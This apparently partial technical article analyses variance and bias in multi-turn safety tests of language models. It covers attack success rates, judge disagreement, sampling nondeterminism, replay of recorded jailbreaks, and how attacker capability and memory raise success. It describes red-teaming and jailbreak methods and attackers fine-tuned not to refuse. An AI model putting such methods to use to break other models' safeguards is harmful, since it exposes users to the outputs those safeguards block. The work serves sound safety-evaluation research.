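# Variance from attacker and user-simulator models in multi-turn safety tests

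## How a multi-turn safety test produces a failure rate

A multi-turn safety test measures how often a language model gives a harmful or otherwise unacceptable answer during a conversation. The model or system being tested is the target. In many tests, a second language model writes the other side of the conversation. This second model is called the attacker (or the auditor, in some auditing tools) if it tries to make the target fail, and a user simulator if it plays an ordinary or vulnerable user without necessarily seeking a failure. A judge, which can be a third model or a fixed rule, then decides whether the conversation contains a failure. The result given in a safety report or to a buyer is often a single percentage for each target.

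The failure rate describes the target and the attacker together. The testers choose the attacker from many possible models and limit its number of turns, and it can write different messages each time it runs. A target with a published failure rate of 30% might have shown 20% or 50% in a test that differed only in the attacker, so readers need some idea of how wide that range is.

Testers accept this complication because single questions miss many failures. *FIGS* (2026) tested sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it should not. The target replied five times in each conversation, and a judge quoted the sentence where each failure was clearest. Only 6% of the sycophancy failures were in the first reply. *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark of 21 scenarios for AI agents, compared success on the first turn with success over 15 rounds, using the same attackers,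 targets and scoring. Attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time on the first turn and 8.3–19.0% of the time over 15 rounds. The targets had no memory of earlier rounds, so the increase must come from the attacker's extra attempts and from what it learned from the replies.

### One run, step by step

A test starts from a list of items, each a harmful goal or scenario. For one item, the attacker and the target hold one conversation, or a bounded series of attempts, and that is a run. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, rebuilt five published methods for multi-turn jailbreaks (conversations that lead a model to produce what it should refuse) on one common loop. They write turn $t$ of the loop as four steps:

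- the attacker's message: $q_t \sim \mathcal{G}(\pi, x, H_{t-1}, e_{<t}; \gamma)$
- the target's reply: $r_t = \mathcal{M}(q_t \mid H_{t-1})$
- the judge's score: $e_t = \mathcal{E}(r_t, x)$
- the control action: $a_t = \mathcal{C}(H_t, e_t)$

Here $x$ is the item and $H_{t-1}$ is the history, which lists all messages and replies before this turn and is empty at the start. The attacker's generating procedure $\mathcal{G}$ produces the next message $q_t$ from a general strategy $\pi$, the item, the history and the scores $e_{<t}$ that earlier replies received. The setting $\gamma$ is either "offline", where the attacker writes all its messages before the conversation begins, or "online", where it writes each message after reading the previous reply.

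The target $\mathcal{M}$ then gives its reply $r_t$, conditional on the message and the history. The judge $\mathcal{E}$ turns the reply into a score $e_t$, which may be a yes or no, a refusal flag or a grade of harmfulness; some judges read the whole history $H_t$ instead of the last reply. Last comes the control rule $\mathcal{C}$, which picks an action $a_t$: go on to the next turn, retry this one with a revised message, restart from an earlier point, or stop. The budget caps all of this by limiting turns, retries, total interactions with the target and the number of strategies the attacker may try. (Zhang and colleagues found that the budget alone moves some methods' success rates a good deal.)

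The tilde in the first expression means that the message is a random draw. A language model writes by sampling each next piece of text from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how often it departs from the most likely choice. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran the attacker at a temperature of 1.2 so that repeated runs under a single strategy would differ. The equals signs in the middle two expressions are slightly misleading, because a target with sampling switched on can also answer the same message in different ways, and a judge that is itself a language model can score the same input differently. The judge's score determines the result and, in many methods, also guides the attacker. A judge that wrongly reports a failure can end a run that would otherwise have continued.

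| Part of the loop | The designer's choice | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Item $x$ | The list, and how the testers compiled it | Which items made the list, if it is a sample from a larger pool |
| Attacker $\mathcal{G}$ | The model, its instructions, strategy and temperature | The wording of every message |
| Target $\mathcal{M}$ | The version and its settings | The wording of every reply |
| Judge $\mathcal{E}$ | The model or rule, and the threshold for a failure | The verdict, if the judge samples |
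| Control rule $\mathcal{C}$ and budget | Limits on turns, retries, restarts and strategies | Usually none of its own, but the stopping point depends on every earlier draw |

### From runs to a rate and its error

The failure rate is the share of runs in which the judge finds a failure. When an attacker takes part, it is usually called the attack success rate (ASR). The denominator varies between tests. Zhang and colleagues count items, so their ASR is the percentage of 159 harmful behaviours for which the attack succeeded. An item counts as one trial even if the attacker restarts several times on it. A tester who counted each restart as a separate trial would get a different percentage from the same transcripts.

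Any such rate is an estimate, and a repetition of the test would give a somewhat different one. The variance of a set of scores is the average squared distance from their mean. If a failure scores 1 and a pass scores 0, and the failure rate is $p$, the variance of a single score is $p(1-p)$. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured rate and the average that endless repetitions of the test would give. For $n$ runs and a measured rate $\hat p$, the binomial formula is

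$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

With 500 runs and a failure rate of 30%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7 / 500} \approx 0.020$, or 2.0 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from about 26% to 34%.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out what this formula covers. He treats the items as draws from a much larger population of possible items and splits the variance of the rate into two parts:

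$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_i) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{n}.$$

The symbol $p_i$ (a change from Miller's notation) is the share of runs on item $i$ that would fail if the testers repeated them forever, and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of single-run results on that item. In one test, half the items might always fail and the other half never fail. In another, every item might fail half the time. Both tests would have failure rates near 50%, and the binomial formula would give them the same standard error, even though all the variance comes from differences between items in the first test and from chance differences between runs of the same item in the second.

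So the formula accounts for variation from both the choice of items and random sampling, provided the runs are independent. Five hundred runs on 500 separately drawn items are independent, but ten runs on each of 50 items are not, because runs on the same item tend to have the same result. Those 500 results therefore carry less information than 500 independent ones would. Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error, which adds a term for every pair of results from the same group. On one reading-comprehension benchmark with several questions per passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the one that assumes independence.

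The other assumption, that the attacker is fixed, is easier to overlook. The formula has no term for the attacker because every $p_i$ is already the rate that this attacker achieves. The *PsychoPass* (2026) data set holds 7,525 attacks on four targets, all from one attacker, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and 69.6% of them succeeded. The binomial formula gives that figure a standard error of about half a percentage point. More runs would measure this small model's success rate more precisely, but they would not show what a stronger model could do. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, three attackers together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best of them found alone, which is some direct evidence that the choice of attacker matters. The error of 2.0 points in the example above is therefore right only for a reader who is interested solely in the attacker used.

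### A published example

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), written for the networking company Cisco, reports results for 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. The multi-turn part comprises 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations. Failure rates ranged from 7.89% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88.30% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off. Turning reasoning on lowered the Grok model's rate to 43.47%, so the target's settings, listed in the table above, can change the result substantially. The models ranked differently on a separate set of 30,090 single-turn prompts. Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest multi-turn failure rate, failed on 34.05% of the single-turn prompts.

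Cisco curated banks of prompts, balancing broad coverage against high success rates, and an attacker adapted its messages from turn to turn. According to a Cisco blog post, every model faced the same prompt banks in the same test harness, which makes comparisons between the models fairer. But Conley and Chang never name the attacker, and they give no temperature, turn limit or judge. They used the success flags already recorded in the data without rechecking them. Cisco's earlier study of eight open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) gives slightly more detail. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) state that an attacker model simulated the attacks and a language model judged them, and they warn that a replication may not produce identical results. The 2026 study extends that work and probably used a similar setup, but Conley and Chang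 do not confirm this. *PsychoPass* discloses more in only a line or two, giving the attacker model, a cap of eight turns and a limit of two backtracks.

Conley and Chang calculate the error with the normal approximation to the binomial, as in the 500-run example, and count each attack as a trial. They acknowledge that the resulting intervals may understate the uncertainty. One likely reason is that there were about 4.8 attacks per conversation, and attacks in the same conversation are unlikely to be independent. If the attacks were divided evenly among the 15 models, each model faced about 466 attacks in 97 conversations. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had a failure rate of 24.68%, the 95% interval is then about 3.9 points either way. If all the attacks in a conversation always succeeded or failed together, the effective sample would be the 97 conversations, and the interval would be about 8.6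 points either way. The correct margin is presumably between 3.9 and 8.6 points.

The headline contrast between 7.89% and 88.30% holds under any of these intervals. But the order of the six models with rates between 11.16% and 13.53% (four from Anthropic and two small versions of GPT-5.4) is close to meaningless, because even the narrower calculation gives each rate an interval of roughly 3 points either way. Neither calculation accounts for the choice of attacker. The published figures don't show whether a different attacker would have moved all 15 rates by two points or by twenty, or moved only some of them.

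### Variance and bias

Variance is how much a test's result changes when someone repeats it with fresh samples, fresh items or another attacker. *evalci* (2026) points out that two evaluations of the same model with sampling switched on can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. Bias is an error that shifts all the results in the same direction, so even their average misses the quantity the tester wants to know. More runs reduce the variance of a failure rate but not its bias.

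Cisco's tests can be biased in both directions. The team chose its prompts partly for their high success rates, so the measured failure rates should be higher than ordinary use would produce, and Conley and Chang say they are not estimating real-world prevalence. In a post about Cisco's public leaderboard, Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley mention that some cloud providers apply content filters that testers cannot switch off. When such a filter blocks an answer, the measured rate is too low for the model alone. It may still be accurate for the service that customers buy, so whether a result is biased depends on what the test is supposed to measure.

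Judges can introduce far larger shifts. For one of the five attack methods that Zhang and colleagues compared, the ASR against GPT-4o was 86.8% with the method's own judge and 17.6% when three judges had to agree. Unanimity is a strict standard and may understate the ASR, but sampling luck cannot explain the 69-point gap, because the judges read the same attack outputs.

Attempts to remove variance can also create bias. Setting a model's temperature to zero makes it always give its most likely answer, which removes the scatter between runs. Miller advises against this and gives a small example with true-or-false questions. Suppose the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between one third and one, depending on the question. With normal sampling, its average score is two thirds. At temperature zero, it gets every question right on which its chance exceeded one half, and the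 average rises to three quarters. Repeated runs now give the same score, but that score is eight points too high as an estimate of how the model performs in normal use.

The attacker can contribute either bias or variance. In a test with a single attacker, a weak one lowers the measured failure rates by an unknown amount in every rerun, and the binomial interval does not widen to reflect this. Within that test, the error is bias. If the testers use ten attackers, the same weakness appears as scatter between attackers, which they can measure and include in the standard error. Including it makes sense only if the claim is about attackers in general and the ten stand in for a larger set (measurement theorists then call the attacker a random facet). For a claim about one named attacker, the other nine are irrelevant.

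## Why repeated runs with the same attacker diverge

Testers can keep the attacker, its instructions, the test item and the target the same and still see a failure in one run and a refusal in the next. Every message is sampled randomly, and each one changes the context for all later messages.

### From one word to a different outcome

The pieces of text that a language model samples are tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and at temperature $T$ the probability of token $i$ is

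$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

and a pseudo-random number then selects one token. Suppose that two tokens are far ahead of the rest and that their scores differ by 1. The lower-scoring one comes up about 30% of the time at a temperature of 1.2, 27% at 1 and 3% at 0.3. So a low temperature makes departures rare at any single step, but a message has many steps. With 20 close choices of this kind in a message, the attacker would depart from its most likely wording at least once in about half of its messages, even at 0.3.

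The model reads its own output before it picks the next token, so one different token can send the rest of the message elsewhere. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe how such differences grow in AI agents, which are systems that use a language model to plan and act. They write one round of an agent's work as

$$S_r \to Y_r \to A_r \to O_r \to S_{r+1},$$

where $S_r$ is everything the agent has available in round $r$, $Y_r$ is the text it generates, $A_r$ is the action that the software reads from this text, and $O_r$ is what comes back. In a safety test, the action is the attacker's message and the observation is the target's reply. A different message tends to get a different reply, the reply enters the history, and the attacker draws its next message from a different distribution. The target's own sampling can start the same process. After a few turns, two runs may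 have little in common apart from the item.

Many of these differences don't affect the outcome, because a target that refuses a request will usually refuse a rewording of it too. The outcome changes when a difference affects whether the target refuses, how the attacker responds to the refusal, or what the control rule does next. For example, the control rule may trigger a retry if the judge's score is just below a threshold, but end the run if the score is just above it.

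Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, measured both kinds of difference. The target was a deliberately vulnerable server with three services, so no second language model added its own randomness. Four attackers each had 100 runs of up to 25 steps, with the same instructions. A run counted as a full success if the attacker compromised all three services.

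| Attacker | Temperature | Full successes in 100 runs | Distinct sequences of attack phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.3 | 85 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.0 | 61 | 28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.3 | 56 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 0.3 | 25 | 69 |

GPT-4o-mini almost never took the same route twice, and its runs began to diverge at about the fourth step. Its 56 successful runs followed 56 different sequences, so very different routes often led to the same result. The Qwen model's results varied the most. It compromised no services in 21 runs, one in 18, two in 36 and all three in 25, so a single run could have produced any of these results. Erdem cites a survey that found earlier studies of this kind typically ran each model one to ten times. If an attacker's true success rate is 56%, an estimate from five runs has a standard error of 22 percentage points.

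The figures for Claude need more care. Erdem's software never set a temperature for it, so it ran at the provider's default of 1.0. The provider's overloaded servers also rejected 91 of 1,135 calls, which cut 39 runs short. The other 61 runs all succeeded, so the attacker's apparent unreliability came mostly from the rejected calls. An earlier draft of the study had counted these calls as safety refusals. The rejections became more common overnight, so Claude's success rate on one of the services fell from 84% in the first 50 runs to 54% in the last 50. Testers who run everything in one batch can easily mistake such a fault for variance in the attacker. Erdem's software also prompted any attacker that stalled or repeated itself to move on, so the results reflect both the attacker and the software.

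### Temperature zero and fixed seeds

The same input often produces different text even when sampling is turned off by setting the temperature to zero. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the cause is rounding. A computer rounds each intermediate result, so $(a+b)+c$ can differ from $a+(b+c)$ in the last digit. Servers process requests in batches, and the make-up of the batch affects the order in which they add the numbers. When the two leading tokens have almost equal scores, a change in the last digit can change which one the model picks.

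The batch size depends on how busy the service is, which an outside tester can neither see nor control. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) mentions another cause, GPU routines that give up a fixed order of operations to run faster. Some models also pass each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks, and the choice of subnetworks can vary with load, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

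The same paper reports a test of OpenAI's API with fixed seeds over thousands of completions, in which divergences were sparse and clustered at a few token positions. Sparse divergences are less of a concern for single answers than for conversations, where everything after the first divergence may differ. If one message in 50 came out differently, an eight-turn conversation (16 messages) would depart from its earlier version about 28% of the time.

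A seed is the number from which a computer generates its pseudo-random sequence, and fixing it makes a sampling model repeat its draws. Hydari and Iqbal express the condition for an exact repetition as

$$Y_r = D_\lambda\big(P_\theta(\cdot \mid S_r),\, R_r\big).$$

In a fixed numerical environment, the model's token probabilities $P_\theta$ in state $S_r$, the decoding procedure $D_\lambda$ and the random number generator's state $R_r$ determine the text $Y_r$. A seed fixes only $R_r$, so batching and model updates can still change the text. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) adds that the rounding differences shift the token probabilities, so they may also matter at temperatures above zero.

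A seed alone also can't make an online attacker repeat a whole conversation, because the attacker reads each reply before it writes again. It will repeat its second message only if the target repeats its first reply. If the testers switch to another target, the same seed gives the same first message, but the rest of the conversation will probably differ. Offline attackers don't have this problem because they don't read the replies.

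Testers who run the models themselves can repeat runs exactly. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a September 2025 demonstration by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which modified its routines to always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. With these routines, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model produced identical outputs in 1,000 runs. The first version reduced the system's throughput by about 61.5%, and the team behind the serving software SGLang later cut the loss to about 34%. Testers can't apply this method to a closed model behind a company's API. Anthropic warns, in documentation quoted by Erdem, that even a temperature of 0.0 will not make results fully deterministic. Erdem also points out that temperature settings are not comparable between providers, because Anthropic's scale runs from 0 to 1, OpenAI's runs from 0 to 2, and each company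 has its own sampling software.

Even if runs repeated perfectly, the attacker would follow the same path every time. The failure rate would then describe only that path, and an attacker's most likely path may not be typical of the others.

### Variance between paths and on a fixed path

Call the full list of attacker messages in a run a path, $Q$, and let $Y$ be 1 if the run ends in a failure by the target and 0 if it doesn't. The law of total variance splits the variance of a single result in two:

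$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Q]\big)}_{\text{between paths}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid Q)\big]}_{\text{on a fixed path}}.$$

The first term measures how much the failure rate differs from one path to another. The second measures the randomness that remains once the attacker's messages are fixed, which comes from the target's sampling and from the judge's, if the judge samples. Miller used the same law to separate differences between items from randomness on a single item. Here it divides that single-item randomness further.

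For example, an attacker might have ten equally likely paths on an item, two that succeed 90% of the time and eight that succeed 5% of the time.

| | Share of paths | Success rate | Squared distance from the mean | Variance on the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong paths | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.4624 | 0.0900 |
| Weak paths | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.0289 | 0.0475 |
| Weighted average | | 0.22 | 0.1156 | 0.0560 |

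The attacker's success rate is 22%, so the total variance is $0.22 \times 0.78 = 0.1716$, the sum of the last two entries in the bottom row. Differences between paths account for 0.1156 of this, or 67%.

This split determines how much the testers learn from five runs. If they draw $m$ fresh paths and run each one $r$ times, the standard error of the measured rate is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.1156}{m} + \frac{0.0560}{mr}}.$$

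Five fresh runs ($m=5$, $r=1$) give a standard error of 18.5 points, compared with 36 points for five replays of one path ($m=1$, $r=5$). Those five replays provide about as much information on the attacker's success rate as 1.4 fresh runs. More replays hardly help, since even 100 replays of one path leave a standard error of 34 points.

The replays will also look more precise than they are. There is an 80% chance that the testers have picked a weak path, and a 77% chance that all five replays of a weak path fail. Overall, there is a 62% chance that they see no successes from an attacker that succeeds in 22% of its runs. When they see none, the binomial formula gives a standard error of zero. With five fresh runs, the chance of seeing no successes is 29%.

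The numbers in this example are invented, and the share of variance between paths could be much smaller. If the attacker used a different wording in every run but each wording worked 22% of the time, the total variance would still be 0.1716, with none of it between paths. Replays would then be as good as fresh runs. The variance between paths depends on how much their success rates differ, so GPT-4o-mini's 98 distinct sequences in Erdem's study don't establish that it is large.

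Testers can estimate how much of the variance is between paths and how much is on a fixed path by recording $m$ fresh runs and replaying each one $r$ times. If $\hat p_j$ is the share of successful replays on path $j$, the average of $\hat p_j(1-\hat p_j)\,r/(r-1)$ estimates the variance on a fixed path. The variance of the $\hat p_j$ values, minus $1/r$ times this average, estimates the variance between paths. The recorded runs have to be a random sample of all runs, including unsuccessful ones.

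An online attacker's messages depend on the target's earlier replies, so chance variation in the target's reply on the second turn, for example, helps determine the path. Some of the variance between paths therefore comes from the target. Calling the first term the attacker's variance and the second the target's is wrong in this case, though roughly right for an offline attacker.

### Replaying recorded attacks

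*Adaptive Adversaries* includes the most informative replay experiment so far. The paper's main experiment had 945 battles, each a run of up to 15 rounds. Jain, Hartmann and Li took 62 of these in which the attack had succeeded and the messages were fully recorded. They sent each sequence of messages three times to each of three targets, for a total of 558 trials.

| Target against which the attack was developed | Replayed on Claude Opus 4.6 | Replayed on GPT-5.4 | Replayed on Gemini 2.5 Pro |
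|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (12 sequences) | 16/36 (44%) | 5/36 (14%) | 3/36 (8%) |
| GPT-5.4 (12 sequences) | 1/36 (3%) | 25/36 (69%) | 26/36 (72%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (38 sequences) | 3/114 (3%) | 6/114 (5%) | 84/114 (74%) |

On the original target, 125 of 186 replays succeeded (67.2%, 95% interval 58% to 76%). On the other two targets, 44 of 372 succeeded (11.8%, 95% interval 7% to 17%). The intervals were calculated with each sequence as one cluster, which includes its three repeats and its results on all targets.

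All 62 sequences had worked once, but a third of the replays on the same target failed, which shows that the target's own randomness matters. The providers may also have changed the models between the original runs and the replays. Selection also helps explain the failures. In the worked example, a tester who kept only the successful runs would collect mostly strong paths but also some weak ones that had been lucky, and 75% of replays would succeed. If $p$ is the success rate of all runs and $q$ is the success rate when successful runs are replayed, the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from differences between paths is $(q-p)/(1-p)$.

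About 11% of the 945 battles succeeded, and with $q = 0.672$ the formula gives a share of about 63%. This figure is rough because the battles cover 21 scenarios, three attackers and three targets, and differences between all of these count as differences between paths. The share could be quite different for a single scenario with one attacker and one target.

Replaying recorded attacks sends every target the same messages, so the attacker adds no variance to the comparison on those particular sequences. But replay biases the comparison, because the attacker developed each sequence by reading the original target's replies and changing its messages until one worked. The messages suit the original target's weaknesses, and the attacker can't adapt them to a new target. A live attacker might have found a different attack that worked. Replay therefore makes a target look safer if the attacks were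 developed against other models.

The gap between 67.2% and 11.8% roughly indicates how large the advantage can be, but part of it is due to selection, because the sequences had already succeeded against one target and not against the others. If a company tests its new model on attacks recorded against last year's models, a low failure rate could mean that the new model is more robust, or only that it is different. The same problem arises when a company patches a model and replays the attacks that broke the old version.

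Leaving out each target's own sequences removes the most obvious unfairness. Gemini's failure rate drops from 60.8% to 40.3%, GPT-5.4's from 19.4% to 7.3% and Opus's from 10.8% to 2.7%. The order stays the same in this case, but the targets now face different sets of attacks. Of the 29 remaining successes against Gemini, 26 come from 12 sequences developed against GPT-5.4. These sequences worked about as well on Gemini as on GPT-5.4 but almost never worked on Opus. Gemini and GPT-5.4 would therefore have had similar failure rates if all the attacks had been developed against GPT-5.4, but rates 68 points apart if all had been developed against Gemini.

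This experiment also suited replay better than most because the targets had no memory of earlier rounds, so each recorded message could stand alone. In an ordinary conversation, the fourth message answers the third reply. If the target gives a different third reply on replay, the recorded fourth message can make little sense. In a separate experiment with the attacker's instructions held fixed, attacks succeeded in 31 of 54 battles when the target started afresh each round and in 17 of 54 when it remembered the conversation. The 67% may therefore not carry over to tests with a continuous conversation.

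Replay is most useful for checking whether a reported failure is repeatable and measuring how much of the variance remains when the attacker's messages don't change. To measure a failure rate that describes the attacker, testers need fresh runs against each target.

### Memory within a run, chance between runs

If runs diverge because the attacker reacts to the target's replies, an attacker that cannot see those replies should behave differently. *Adaptive Adversaries* tested this by comparing attackers with and without memory of their earlier attempts and the target's replies. Two attackers (Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) faced two targets on three scenarios, with three battles for each combination and up to 15 attempts per battle. The attackers won 13 of 36 battles with this memory and 0 of 36 without it, under the same limit on attempts.

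The difference is too large to be chance (Fisher's exact test gives $p = 0.00007$), but the experiment is small. Opus won 11 of the 13 battles, so the result largely reflects one attacker. In two of the 13, the target approved code in which the attacker had already repaired the fault, which arguably isn't a failure. The 95% interval for the memoryless attacker extends to 9.6%, so its true success rate may not be zero. The attacker with memory also saw feedback from the scoring program, and the experiment cannot separate the value of this feedback from that of the replies.

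The result shows that letting each reply shape the attacker's next message can decide the outcome. Without memory, the 15 attempts are draws from much the same distribution, and chance differences between them tend to average out within the battle. With memory, an early reply can steer the attacker towards or away from a strong line of attack, so the feedback that makes these attackers effective also allows small early differences to grow.

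A result from Zhang and colleagues seems at first to conflict with this. They compared two ways to vary conversations on the same item, using message generators from the attack methods Crescendo and XTeaming. The Crescendo generator used one fixed strategy and relied on high-temperature sampling for variety. The XTeaming generator used a different strategy from a prepared list for each run. The rest of the loop was the same. Each generator had up to 15 complete runs per item, and the testers dropped an item once an attack on it succeeded.

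The fixed strategy reached a high success rate within the first few runs. The list's success rate rose more gradually, and the two ended at comparable levels. Sampling alone therefore produced conversations different enough to succeed on items where earlier runs had failed. The attacker kept no memory between runs, but it read the replies within each run, which the memoryless attacker in *Adaptive Adversaries* could not do. The two results are compatible if long attacks work because the attacker reads the replies, and fresh sampling is enough to make the attacks differ.

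Zhang and colleagues also measured how similar the messages were in different runs, using a model that turns texts into vectors to compare their meanings. Against GPT-4o, first messages had an average similarity of 0.81 with the fixed strategy and 0.77 with the list. Averaged over all turns, the figures were 0.815 and 0.809. The list produced slightly more varied messages at first, but most of this difference disappeared as the conversations went on, possibly because they all lead towards the same harmful goal. Average similarity can miss small differences in meaning that separate a strong path from a weak one. Naming the attacker's strategy in a report does not specify the path it took. Two teams that use the same strategy with sampling on can expect different conversations and, on some items, different outcomes.

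### How quickly repeated scores settle

Few safety tests report repeated runs, and those that do often include too few to measure the variation well. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) repeated six combinations of model and test condition three times each. The standard deviation of the attack success rate ranged from 0 to 11.5 points and averaged 7.1. The rates are consistent with only ten tasks in one condition and six in the other, in which case a different outcome on a single task would move the rate by 10 or 17 points. A standard deviation estimated from three runs is also very uncertain. If the rates were normally distributed, the true value could plausibly be between half and six times the estimate. The standard deviation of 0 for GPT-5.4 in one condition is therefore weak evidence of stability.

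The paper attributes the variance solely to the attacker's dialogue, on the grounds that the scoring is deterministic once the target's actions are fixed. But the target might act differently if it received the same messages again, and only replaying those messages could separate this source of variance from the attacker's.

In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) tested the stability of SimpleAudit, a tool for comparing models where no labelled safety benchmark is available. Its judge grades the severity of any failure, and the tool averages the grades into a score from 0 to 100, where higher is safer. The researchers ran each combination of models ten times on a set of eight scenarios, then measured how far the average score for subsets of those runs was from the ten-run score. For safe targets, the mean deviation fell from 8.3 points with one run to 0.9 points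 with nine. For targets whose ability to refuse had been removed, it was below 2 points with three or more runs. The researchers concluded that ten runs bring the score to within roughly one point.

The first of these figures is informative. With a single run, a safe target's score was typically 8 points away from its ten-run average, so one run is a poor basis for comparing models. The figure of 0.9 says much less, because a subset of nine runs shares all its members with the ten-run set. Let $\bar x$ be the ten-run average and leave out run $j$, with score $x_j$. The average of the other nine differs from $\bar x$ by

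$$\frac{10\bar x - x_j}{9} - \bar x = \frac{\bar x - x_j}{9}.$$

The deviation with nine runs is therefore exactly one ninth of the deviation with one run, whatever the data, even if the target is highly erratic. Dividing 8.3 by 9 gives 0.92, the published figure. With all ten runs, the deviation would be zero.

A buyer wants to know how far the ten-run score may be from the average of endless reruns. If the runs are independent and their scores roughly normal, a mean deviation of 8.3 points from the ten-run average implies about 8.7 points from the long-run average. Independent errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so the average of nine runs would typically be off by 2.9 points and the average of ten by 2.8. This is about three times the error estimated from the subsets. The standard error is about 3.5 points for a ten-run score and about 4.9 points for the difference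 between two such scores.

Using more scenarios reduces the error from rerunning a test, since chance differences on one scenario partly cancel those on another. In a case study with 36 Norwegian scenarios, Gautam and colleagues found standard deviations between reruns of 4.4 and 5.0 points for the two largest versions of the Borealis model. With ten runs of each, the difference between their average scores has a standard error of about 2.1 points. The two versions scored 42.3 and 43.7, and Gautam and colleagues rightly treat this 1.4-point gap as a plateau. The gaps of 6 to 14 points between Borealis and Google's Gemma 3 at the three larger sizes are well outside the rerun error if Gemma's scores vary about as much. This error covers only the variation between runs that use the same scenarios, attacker and judge.

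## How the choice of attacker model changes the result

To learn how much a result depends on the attacker, testers have to change only the attacker. When Zhang and colleagues compare attack methods, they keep the same judge and the same number of turns, retries and sampled strategies, because a change in any of these could be mistaken for a difference between attackers.

### Capability relative to the target

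*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attackers and targets. The 22 attackers were open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the 29 targets also included closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Safety-trained models often refuse to write attacks, so the researchers first fine-tuned the attackers not to refuse. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in 14 subject categories on which random guessing scores about 0.11. The fine-tuned attackers scored between 0.15 and 0.62.

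Each attacker made up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. A request counted as a success if a judge that took no part in the attack rated any of the answers harmful. Where the researchers ran several attack methods on an attacker-target pair, they kept the highest success rate. The rates are therefore higher than a single attempt would give.

Averaged over all targets, the success rate rose almost in a straight line with the attacker's MMLU-Pro score. (The paper gives the rank correlation as above 0.88 in one place and above 0.84 in another.) For a single target, the researchers relate success to the gap in capability between attacker and target:

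$$\delta = \mathrm{logit}(a) - \mathrm{logit}(t), \qquad \mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{ASR}) = k\,\delta + b, \qquad \mathrm{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Here $a$ and $t$ are the MMLU-Pro scores of the attacker and the target. The intercept $b$ determines the success rate when the two are equally capable, and the slope $k$ determines how quickly the odds of success change with the gap. Each target has its own $k$ and $b$. On the percentage scale, the line becomes an S-shaped curve that flattens near 0% and 100%.

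The fitted values for four of the targets imply the following success rates against three of the attackers:

| Attacker (MMLU-Pro score) | Llama 3 8B (0.40) | Llama 3.1 8B (0.41) | Vicuna 7B (0.22) | Qwen 2.5 72B (0.63) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B (0.21) | 5% | 14% | 52% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (0.40) | 14% | 38% | 80% | 71% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B (0.62) | 34% | 69% | 93% | 94% |

Replacing the weakest of these attackers with the strongest raises the rate by about 30 points for Llama 3 8B and about 67 points for Qwen 2.5 72B. The published figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which attacker model was used. The target's safety training also matters, since the two Llama models have almost the same capability but quite different rates.

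The curves describe the overall trend better than they describe individual pairs. On the logit scale, the capability gap explained an average of 64% of the variance in success rates, with a standard deviation of 13 points between targets. The 95% prediction intervals were up to 46 percentage points wide on average. Some of this spread is sampling error, because a rate based on 50 requests has a standard error of up to 7 points. The fit was worst for the Llama 2 models, which were far more robust than expected from their capability. For the 7-billion-parameter version, 11 of the 23 observations fell outside the 95% interval.

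The overall height of the curve is also in doubt. To forecast how often human testers will succeed against future models, Panfilov and colleagues use a median line with $k = 1.73$ and an intercept of $b = -0.79$, which gives a success rate of 31% when attacker and target are equally capable. But most of the intercepts in their appendix are positive. The median for the 23 targets left after excluding Llama 2 and Llama 3 8B is 1.23, which corresponds to 77%. This discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion that stronger attackers succeed more often, but it makes the general curve a poor basis for estimating an expected failure rate.

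Another limit for multi-turn tests is that only one of the four attack methods, Crescendo, holds a continuous conversation with the target. The researchers ran it on a subset of pairs that excluded the weakest attackers and all closed targets, so the fits mostly describe repeated single-turn attempts. Crescendo did worse overall than the two best single-turn methods on a similar number of queries, though it had an advantage on some of the more robust targets. The researchers suspect that its original success was due in large part to using GPT-4 as the attacker.

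### What general capability leaves out

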